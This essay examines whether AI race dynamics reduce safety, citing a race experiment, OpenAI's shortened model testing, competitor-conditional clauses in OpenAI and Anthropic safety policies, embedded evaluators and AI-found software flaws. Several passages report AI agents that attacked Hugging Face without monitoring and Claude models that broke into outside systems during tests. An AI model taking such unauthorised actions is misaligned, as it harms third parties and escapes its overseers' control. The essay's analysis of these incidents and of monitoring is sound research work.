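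Matching might also prevent harms other than war. If a state falls behind and then gives up territory or policies without fighting, researchers who count only wars will record its decision not to match as a success. Someone who fears domination more than war needs evidence about such concessions, including those that nobody openly demanded.

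## Testing whether competition reduces safety

Matching a rival may save a country or company from domination but still leave it worse off, if a closer race leads developers to take fewer precautions. This is the main part of the claim that matching a rival does harm. Formal race models assume this effect, so testing it requires evidence of how people and companies behave when they compete.

### A race for two pounds

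In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested for the effect in a laboratory-style game. They recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both participants chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race should have lasted nine rounds on average.

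Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Participants earned 1 unit each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe one earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and participants who tied split the prize.

Unsafe choices could lead to a setback that wiped out the winner's earnings. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had made unsafe choices in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing their earnings.

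These rules imply the following expected earnings for one participant in a nine-round race.

| Choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single unsafe choice was enough to beat a safe rival, whose earnings would fall from 59 to about 9, and it carried little risk even under the highest cap. Participants in all three groups were therefore strongly tempted to play unsafe. With a 10% cap, two participants who played unsafe throughout earned slightly more than two who played safe, so unsafe play in that group was hardly a mistake.

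### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, recording them publicly before collecting data, and both failed. They expected participants to play more safely with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, but in both groups the average participant chose unsafe development 56% of the time. With groups this large, a true difference of more than about seven percentage points is unlikely. They also expected participants' appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

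The researchers added the group with the 10% cap later, after seeing that participants did not behave as the original model predicted. That group chose unsafe development 64% of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference between the groups, but the averages are clear.) But the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the participants with a 10% cap and only 23% of those with a 60% cap. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and risk preference.

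The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after the predictions had failed. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest model the coefficient is 0.607, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8 (95% interval about 1.3 to 2.7). A participant with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a safe choice by the rival would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one.

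That figure applies to participants who had just played safe themselves and whose position in the race was average. It also depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of regression that lets each pair have its own general tendency to play unsafe. In a regression of that type, the coefficient is only 0.282, an odds ratio of about 1.3, and it narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

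The pattern also doesn't prove that one participant's choice caused the other's. Suppose Ann always plays unsafe and Ben copies her one round later. Each of Ben's unsafe choices then comes just before one of Ann's, so a regression could make it look as if she is responding to him. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these are associations, not causal effects. Pairing people with a computer that chose at random would show more clearly whether a partner's choices affect their own.

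The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among participants who had just played safe against a safe rival, those further ahead were less likely to play unsafe next. This result is barely significant when the regression includes each participant's first choice (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without it (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect is the opposite, with those further ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

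The rules also gave participants who were behind a reason other than fear to play unsafe. Only a winner or a tied participant could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect an extra 1.4 units a round by playing unsafe, at no risk. An AI developer in last place can still suffer a setback, and its model might still harm people.

### The missing comparison

Every participant in this experiment competed. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but not the competition, so their results can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. On average, participants chose unsafe development 58% of the time. People playing alone for similar rewards might also have chosen it 58% of the time, which would mean competition added nothing, or only 30% of the time, which would mean competition nearly doubled the rate.

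They list the constant level of competition among the study's limitations, but still conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. That may be good policy, but this experiment can't support it because it had no group that did not compete. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, gave Han funding for research on this subject.

Older experiments on contests come closer to the missing comparison. In the studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people took more risks when doing so improved their rank, when they were unlikely to win and when the winner received a larger share of the prize. But the results also depended on the rules of the contest and on how people had done in earlier rounds. These studies make it plausible that competition encourages risk-taking, but they are less informative about AI companies, where a decision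 passes through safety staff, lawyers and a board, and may harm people outside the race.

### From six months to a few days

Company records show how AI developers behave, although they are much messier than experimental data. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave testers before releasing a model. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days for o3, a much more capable model. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who described the testing as less thorough.

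METR, an outside research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, also said publicly that it had evaluated OpenAI's new models "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*. METR expected that more effort would have drawn out better performance. Haste can make a release more dangerous because testers who run out of time may underestimate what a model can do.

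The sources also complained about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for dangerous tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, to see how capable someone could make them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older and weaker models. A former employee criticised the company for testing an unfinished version of a model and releasing a later one. OpenAI replied that the two versions were nearly identical.

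OpenAI said the tests were shorter because it had automated many of them, which is plausible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, describes automated evaluations that are required for every covered model before release, and slower "deep dives" by experts that the company's safety advisers can request. OpenAI says it needs the automated tests because new reasoning methods let it improve models more often and with less training. A company with no competitors might make the same change for the same reason.

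The number of days spent on testing is therefore a poor measure of safety. If a six-month manual process finds 7 of 10 dangerous faults and a five-day automated one finds 8, the shorter test is better. If the automated one finds only 4, the company has tested less thoroughly, but a reporter who counts days will describe both cases the same way. A better measure would be the share of faults that testers catch. Researchers could estimate it by planting known faults in a model, or by counting the dangerous abilities that outsiders discover after release.

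Counting days before release has also become more misleading since 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. Much of the checking now happens during training, so a count that starts when testers receive the finished model would miss it.

Eight insiders said testing had become less thorough as well as faster, and better tools do not explain missing tests. Together with METR's statement, their accounts are fair evidence that OpenAI tested less carefully in early 2025 than it had promised. The evidence that competition was the reason is weaker, because it comes from what sources said about the company's motives. OpenAI had more close rivals in 2025 than when it tested GPT-4, but it also had more products, more customers and better automation.

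### What the safety policies allow

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published the new version of its framework. In it, OpenAI writes that if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The company must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

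OpenAI's reason is that the other developer's release would already have raised the danger to the world and limited how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. A terrorist who can download a model without safeguards gains little from breaking into one that has them. This reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse but much weaker for models that cause harm on their own initiative, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger of the first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have done just as much damage if another company's agents had also been out of control.

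Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, quoting OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's announcement followed that statement with the same conditions, which are stricter than the quoted phrase suggests but could still let standards fall a long way. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and one careless developer scores 2 while four others score 8. If all four had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the careless one. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each of the four would judge its own case and might decide that it adds little to the risk.

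Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, whatever other developers did. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the promise to delay depends on competitors and covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

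| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until the lead is gone |
| All close competitors can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| It has no clear lead and a close competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

In the first case the promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic does not say how many months count as significant, so the commitment depends on the company's own assessment of its lead. The last row describes the situation that people who make arms-race arguments usually have in mind, and there Anthropic leaves itself free to choose what to do.

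Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint helps only if others show it too. It argues that if one developer paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen", but it dropped its unconditional promise because the situation seemed likely enough to prepare for.

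A conditional promise can also make a race safer. If competitors know that Anthropic will be careful as long as they are, they have one more reason to be careful. In a model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their experiment, participants who start safely and then copy their rival do best when the cap on risk is 90%. When the cap is lower, starting with an unsafe choice does better. The researchers chose the model's strategies after seeing the data, so the model is an illustration rather than a separate test. But it suggests that conditional promises work best when everyone believes the danger is large.

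### Permission and behaviour

These clauses are the clearest written evidence that competition affects safety policy, because both companies cite competition as the reason for them. But a clause shows only what a company allows itself to do. OpenAI may never use its exception, and a company with no such clause can reduce its safety work without announcing it. In April 2025, reports of rushed testing at OpenAI came out before the company published its clause, so it did not need the clause to shorten its tests.

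The old promises were not firm either, since Anthropic wrote its earlier policy itself and could amend it, as it later did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old version as a commitment to pause development under set conditions, but since it was voluntary, nobody outside the company could enforce it. Adding an exception to a promise that a company can already withdraw is a smaller change than repealing a law. How much the change mattered depends on whether Anthropic would have paused under the old rule in a case where it now goes ahead.

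The stated reasons also deserve some caution, because a company that simply wanted to release models faster would have an incentive to describe the change as a response to careless rivals. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of conflict of interest in the section on its safety goals, where it writes that work towards them can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

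Both policies would leave some record of what the companies do. OpenAI must announce any use of its exception. If Anthropic decides that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by citing other developers' models, it must explain in a published report how that comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Researchers could count how often Anthropic uses this argument and check whether its precautions weaken afterwards. The test depends on the companies keeping these rules. Anthropic still had an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, from July 2026, but OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework.

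### What accidents cost a competitor

Competition might also make developers more careful, if accidents slow them down and drive customers away. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this argument. Besides the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped a significant number of research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said people are "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the work needed to meet the new rules is done, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A second stop in September lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

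However, precautions also take time. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents had not been monitored, and that the monitoring OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs uses about 20% more computing power. If a company monitored all of its training this way and bought no extra chips, a year's training would take about ten weeks longer. The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total and affected only part of OpenAI's work. By this rough estimate, a company that cared only about speed could have lost less time by skipping the monitoring and accepting the pauses.

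The count leaves out OpenAI's delayed training run and cancelled release, and a worse accident could have hurt the company far more. But the comparison shows that the risk of losing time will not always lead a company to take enough care, especially when outsiders bear much of the harm.

OpenAI says that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", which counts against the idea that safety work saves as much time as it takes. It also counts against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice, because OpenAI accepted slower releases while its rivals were still releasing models. But it did so only after a public accident.

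Boeing's 737 MAX shows that the prospect of large losses may not be enough to make a company careful. Boeing developed the aircraft to compete with a new Airbus model, and a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that this pressure had led it to cut costs and protect its schedule. Two crashes killed 346 people. US regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion. Taking more care would have been far better for Boeing commercially, but competition still pushed it to take less. Taking less care is certain to save managers time now, while an accident is only a possibility and may happen after they have left.

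There is less evidence that customers reward reliability in AI. They may leave over failures that harm them, such as an agent that deletes their files, but they have much less reason to leave over harm to outsiders, as in the Hugging Face attack. Customers who notice a danger may also stay because they lack a good alternative. Some Boeing customers cancelled their orders, but others kept them, partly because Airbus had a waiting list of several years.

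This difference suggests measuring competition's effect on the two kinds of safety separately. If customers reward reliability, competition should lead developers to fix the faults that customers notice. If the pressure to rush outweighs the incentive to be careful where nobody is checking, developers should spend less on preventing harm to outsiders as competition increases. A researcher who measured both kinds of safety together could find no overall change, even though one had improved and the other had got worse.

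## Testing whether safety work needs a leading model

Although competition can make developers less careful, some of the people most worried about AI have chosen to compete. They give two reasons for needing models as good as anyone's. The first, the frontier-access claim, is that researchers can do important safety work only on frontier models. The second is that a leading company can influence its rivals to behave better, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Either could be true without the other, so they need separate tests.

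### Building a model and having access to one

To support the frontier-access claim, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He describes current models as an almost endless source of insight.

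If he is right, safety researchers need recent models, but they don't necessarily need to build them. He compares models three years apart, while the leading developers are only months apart. A company six months behind would have the same research opportunities six months later. Independent researchers may also be able to study the leader's model through one of several kinds of access.

| Kind of access | What a researcher can do |
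|---|---|
| Paid use of a released model | Give it tasks and study what it does |
| Downloaded model | Also retrain it and examine its internal workings |
| Employee-like access | Study unreleased models, training data and logs, and question staff |
| Building the model | All of the above, and decide how to train it |

Paid access is not always enough, because companies don't release some of their best models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an Anthropic model from August 2026 that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and was for internal use only. Outsiders could study it only if Anthropic gave them access.

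A safety-minded developer can therefore argue that it has to build frontier models because a careless leader might refuse to let anyone study its own. This is more convincing than saying that only builders can do the research, but the obstacle is a lack of permission, which a law could partly fix. Illinois has taken a step in that direction by requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits will check only whether developers comply with the law, which is narrower than letting researchers study whatever they like.

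### What small models were enough for

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can do alignment research. The study, which came largely from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

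The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On all seven failures where human safety researchers had proposed ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

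These results count against the broad form of the frontier-access claim. Anyone could download the small models, two of which dated from 2024. Opus 4.8 was on sale to the public, and Anthropic had already released a better model, Claude Fable 5. An outsider could have run each agent for about $4 an hour, plus the cost of the chip.

In an earlier Anthropic experiment that also used small models, agents looked for ways to train a stronger model using a weaker one as the teacher. The stronger model had only 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two human researchers working for seven days recovered 23% of the performance gap between the two models. The agents recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

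However, neither result shows that the same methods would work at the frontier. The largest small model in the 2026 study had 7 billion parameters, so the larger models used to check the methods had at most about 33 billion. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that already had public tests. They acknowledge that some failures may be new at the frontier, or may have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. The best remaining argument for the frontier-access claim is that nobody can study a failure in a model that doesn't have it.

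Much alignment research also has no clear measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for this reason, AI agents doing the research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then be confident that its next model was safe when it was not. Good scores on well-defined failures do little to address this worry.

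### Findings that needed a developer's help

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that outsiders could not have run alone. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

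The 65% is probably somewhat inflated because it was the best of many attempts on the same audit, and it covers only the ten failures. Sonnet 5 also looked for a new solution instead of reusing one from the small models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the small models' methods carry over. The experiment required an unreleased version of an advanced model, but not a leading one, and a developer in third place has early versions of its own models to study.

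Research on real incidents often depends on a developer's records. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic investigated and could not find a single cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and suggested that changes in training were responsible. Outsiders with only the released models might have noticed the decline but could not have compared it with changes in training. Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It missed the problem until after the incidents, even though it had built the models and kept all the records.

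Outsiders can make such findings if a developer gives them access. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, documented the Hugging Face attack, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and METR then began investigating Anthropic's incidents. METR builds no frontier models, but for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) it used unredacted drafts to check Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. However, it had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, which is a disadvantage of studying someone else's model.

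### Recording which model each result used

These examples are too few to settle whether safety work needs a leading model. A better test would list the major safety results of the past few years and record which model each one used.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) show how to measure a model's distance from the frontier. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, they compared the language models evaluated in 12,668 papers with the best model available to the public at the time of each paper's testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. For the 746 papers that stated when testing took place, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. The dates for the other papers were mostly estimates, so anyone using this method on safety research should ask the researchers when they ran their tests.

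These papers were about fields such as medicine, law and education, so they don't show which models safety research needs. But some tested a cheap model when a stronger one from the same family was available, so researchers who use a weak model don't always lack a better one. Using an old model also doesn't make a result wrong. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records in which the newest model was typically about nine months old, argues that a mechanism's durability can't be judged from age alone.

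For each safety result, a tester would record:

- the model's rank, its age and its distance from the best released model and, if known, the best internal one;
- the kind of access the researchers had;
- whether anyone repeated the work on a stronger model, and whether the result held.

The tester should choose the major results without knowing which models the researchers used. Leading companies' results may still dominate the list because these companies have more money and get more attention, even if weaker models would have worked just as well.

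Suppose the list has 40 results, 24 of them from models more than 10 points behind the frontier. Researchers have repeated 15 of those 24 on stronger models, and 12 of the 15 (80%) held. Nobody has repeated the other nine, so the share of all 24 that would hold could be anywhere from 50% to 88%.

The remaining 16 results came from models near the frontier, and the tester should try to repeat them on older models. If a result also appears in a year-old model, the researchers did not need a frontier model to find it. If it appears only in the newest models, a developer six months behind would have found it about six months later. That delay matters most if the result reveals a failure that could do serious harm before the developer catches up.

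A developer with a leading model can still face delays in safety research. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models made biological weapons more likely, but reported that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

### How safety policies spread

In a race to the top, one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity is supposed to lead others to adopt it. The example with the longest record is the safety policy, in which a developer describes which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed.

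| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its safety policy |
| October 2023 | The UK government publishes links to seven companies' answers about safety |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a policy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a policy; days later, 16 companies promise one at a summit in Seoul |
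| February 2025 | Deadline for the Seoul promises |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies have policies |

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Both may have learned from Anthropic, but they had other reasons to act. METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The UK government also asked leading companies about "responsible capability scaling" (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023) before either rival had published a policy.

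Rishi Bommasani of Stanford raised the same difficulty about the White House commitments. In MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), he said it was unclear whether companies would have taken these measures anyway.

The timing of most later policies fits a government deadline better than gradual imitation of Anthropic. A year after Anthropic's policy, only four companies had one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The signatories in Seoul had to publish theirs by the Paris summit of February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the twelve policies that year. But governments may have asked for these documents because Anthropic had shown that a company could write one. Laws in California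 and New York now require something similar.

Neither influence reached every company. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that most of the 16 companies did not fully keep their promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a policy, including Mistral in France and Zhipu AI in China. This matters for the arms-race argument about countries because the race to the top is least useful if it doesn't affect the rivals people fear most.

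Counting policies also overstates how much companies copied. METR found that nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight specified when the company would stop developing a model. Companies also may not follow their policies.

Dated drafts and internal messages would help distinguish between the explanations. If imitation was the cause, rivals should have started writing their own policies after seeing Anthropic's and copied details that no government had asked for. If regulation was the cause, they should have started after a government request or close to a deadline. If a shared event was the cause, several companies should have started at about the same time, before seeing each other's work.

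Companies can copy weaker rules too. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy relaxes some promises when rivals are careless, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### From a pledge to a desk in the office

The promise to admit embedded evaluators spread much faster. Amodei made it for Anthropic on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman made it for OpenAI the same day. On 29 September, both companies signed a White House accord on independent evaluation, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports.

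The promise took longer to carry out. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* dates Anthropic's arrangement with METR to 15 October. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees | Four organisations; Apollo sends six people for four months, and Transluce starts with six weeks |
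| Access | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and staff for each agreed task; no access to Slack, the internal chat system |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Mainly alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Publication | No prior approval; limited redactions | Terms vary; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

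Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but says it falls well short of Altman's promise, partly because none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected that the terms make it easy for the company to hide information. They had a dispute with OpenAI, but had also worked closely with outside evaluators while employed there.

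Anthropic's arrangements are not fully independent either. The first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a business partner that Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Altman's promise is good evidence of imitation, because he made it in response to Anthropic's, on the same day. The pilot is weaker evidence, because OpenAI presented it as a way of meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. But the accord may have been based on Amodei's idea, so he could have influenced OpenAI through the government.

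The Hugging Face attack in July, which helped to prompt Amodei's essay, had also given OpenAI its own reason to invite outsiders in. Outside scrutiny was already growing before the attack. OpenAI described its use of outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and published advice on such tests in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies, had argued since January 2026 that auditors need deep access to non-public information.

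Some outside testing would therefore probably have continued without Amodei's essay. The essay added continuing, employee-like access, so a researcher estimating his influence should look only at that. OpenAI promised such access but did not include it in its first agreements.

### Influence from second place

Amodei's November essay cites recruitment as evidence. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

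Amodei is well placed to see this, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and being interested in a practice is not the same as adopting it. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. They might behave better as a result, but the effect could fade once they discovered their mistake.

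A researcher could ask candidates confidentially why they chose one company over another, then check whether the rejected companies adopted the practices they cited within a year. The study should include practices that candidates praised but no rival copied, so that it doesn't select only the successes.

Even if recruitment works as Amodei describes, that doesn't show that a company has to lead. He concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works when a company is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz responds to this concession by pointing out that a company can have such influence from second or joint first place.

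The history of safety policies supports Mowshowitz. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, and OpenAI still followed within three months. METR helped to start the practice without building a model, although it needed a developer to try the idea first. The promise about embedded evaluators spread in a day, while Anthropic was at or near the front, but the Hugging Face attack had just made every company more worried. The two cases differ too much to show how much influence a lead adds.

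A larger comparison would cover many practices and record which developer adopted each one first and where that developer ranked at the time. Suppose rivals copied 12 of 20 practices from the leader (60%) and 10 of 20 from a close second (50%). Something other than leading could explain the difference. For example, a leader with plenty of revenue might adopt cheaper practices first, which rivals would also find easier to copy.

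### Whether a careful entrant speeds up the race

A safety-minded company can improve its rivals' conduct and still increase the danger if it makes them hurry. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to pursue a race to the top on safety, which encourages others to join both races. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, in which case copying them would improve safety little.

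Anthropic's founding shows how an entrant could speed up the field. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes its founders' departure from OpenAI as a transfer of knowledge about scaling up models like GPT-3. The paper treats this as a strength, because Anthropic combined proven ability with a legal structure that committed it to safety. But the departure also gave OpenAI a competitor that already knew how to build such models. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic influenced the race before it had released a product.

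One report about one launch doesn't show how much faster the whole field moved. The founders might have done similar work had they stayed at OpenAI, and Google was a competitor already. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know:

- whether rivals moved releases forward or cut testing after learning of Anthropic's plans;
- whether Anthropic's investors would otherwise have funded other frontier developers;
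- which of Anthropic's technical advances rivals copied, and how soon they would have found them on their own.

Product releases allow a rougher test. Suppose that after Anthropic enters the market for coding models, the time between its rivals' coding releases falls from six months to four, while the time between their releases of a similar product that Anthropic doesn't sell falls from six months to five. The difference-in-differences estimate is that Anthropic's entry shortened the interval by one month. The estimate assumes that releases of both products would otherwise have sped up equally, which is doubtful if coding was becoming more profitable anyway.

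The effect on safety also depends on whether the company leads. Suppose a leading company lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point through its example but raises it by 0.8 points by speeding up rivals, for a net reduction of 0.2 points. As a close second, it might lower the chance by 0.8 points and raise it by only 0.4, for a net reduction of 0.4 points. The company would then do more good in second place, even though it would have more influence in first.

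## Testing whether defenders need the attackers' level of AI

Some developers say they need leading models for defence as well as for safety research. They argue that criminals and hostile states will attack with the best AI they can get, so only equally capable AI can protect people. Cybersecurity is the best place to test this defensive parity claim, because in 2026 AI companies gave selected defenders early access to powerful models and published some of the results.

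### From a flaw to a safer system

After an AI model finds a flaw in software, attackers can still exploit the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed a repair, or patch. To produce the patch, someone first has to check that the flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who then write the patch, test it and release it.

The slowest of these steps limits the whole process. In an invented example, a model finds 1,000 real flaws a month, but people can check and report only 200, maintainers can repair only 100, and users install only 50 of the repairs. If a model found 2,000 flaws a month, users would still install only 50 repairs. It would help only if it picked out the most dangerous flaws, so that people could deal with those first.

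Models do not yet rate the severity of software flaws reliably. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes the software company Echo's review of 27 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had rated for severity. Outside experts disagreed with 14 of the ratings, and the model had overstated the danger in 13 of those. Only one of its eight "critical" ratings held up.

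AI can speed up the later steps too, since models can write patches. But very small teams maintain much of the software that everyone shares. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers were responsible for more than 90% of the code added in a year. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some maintainers have asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they need time to design repairs.

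### What Anthropic's project has repaired

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could secure important software before others had similar models. It added about 150 more organisations in June.

Anthropic also scans open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May totals to a public mailing list, so outsiders can compare them with the figures Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

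| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but for every new patch, Anthropic's models found about 28 more possible flaws.

By November outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to repair, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Echo also doubted that the findings reviewed by May were a random sample. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside review.

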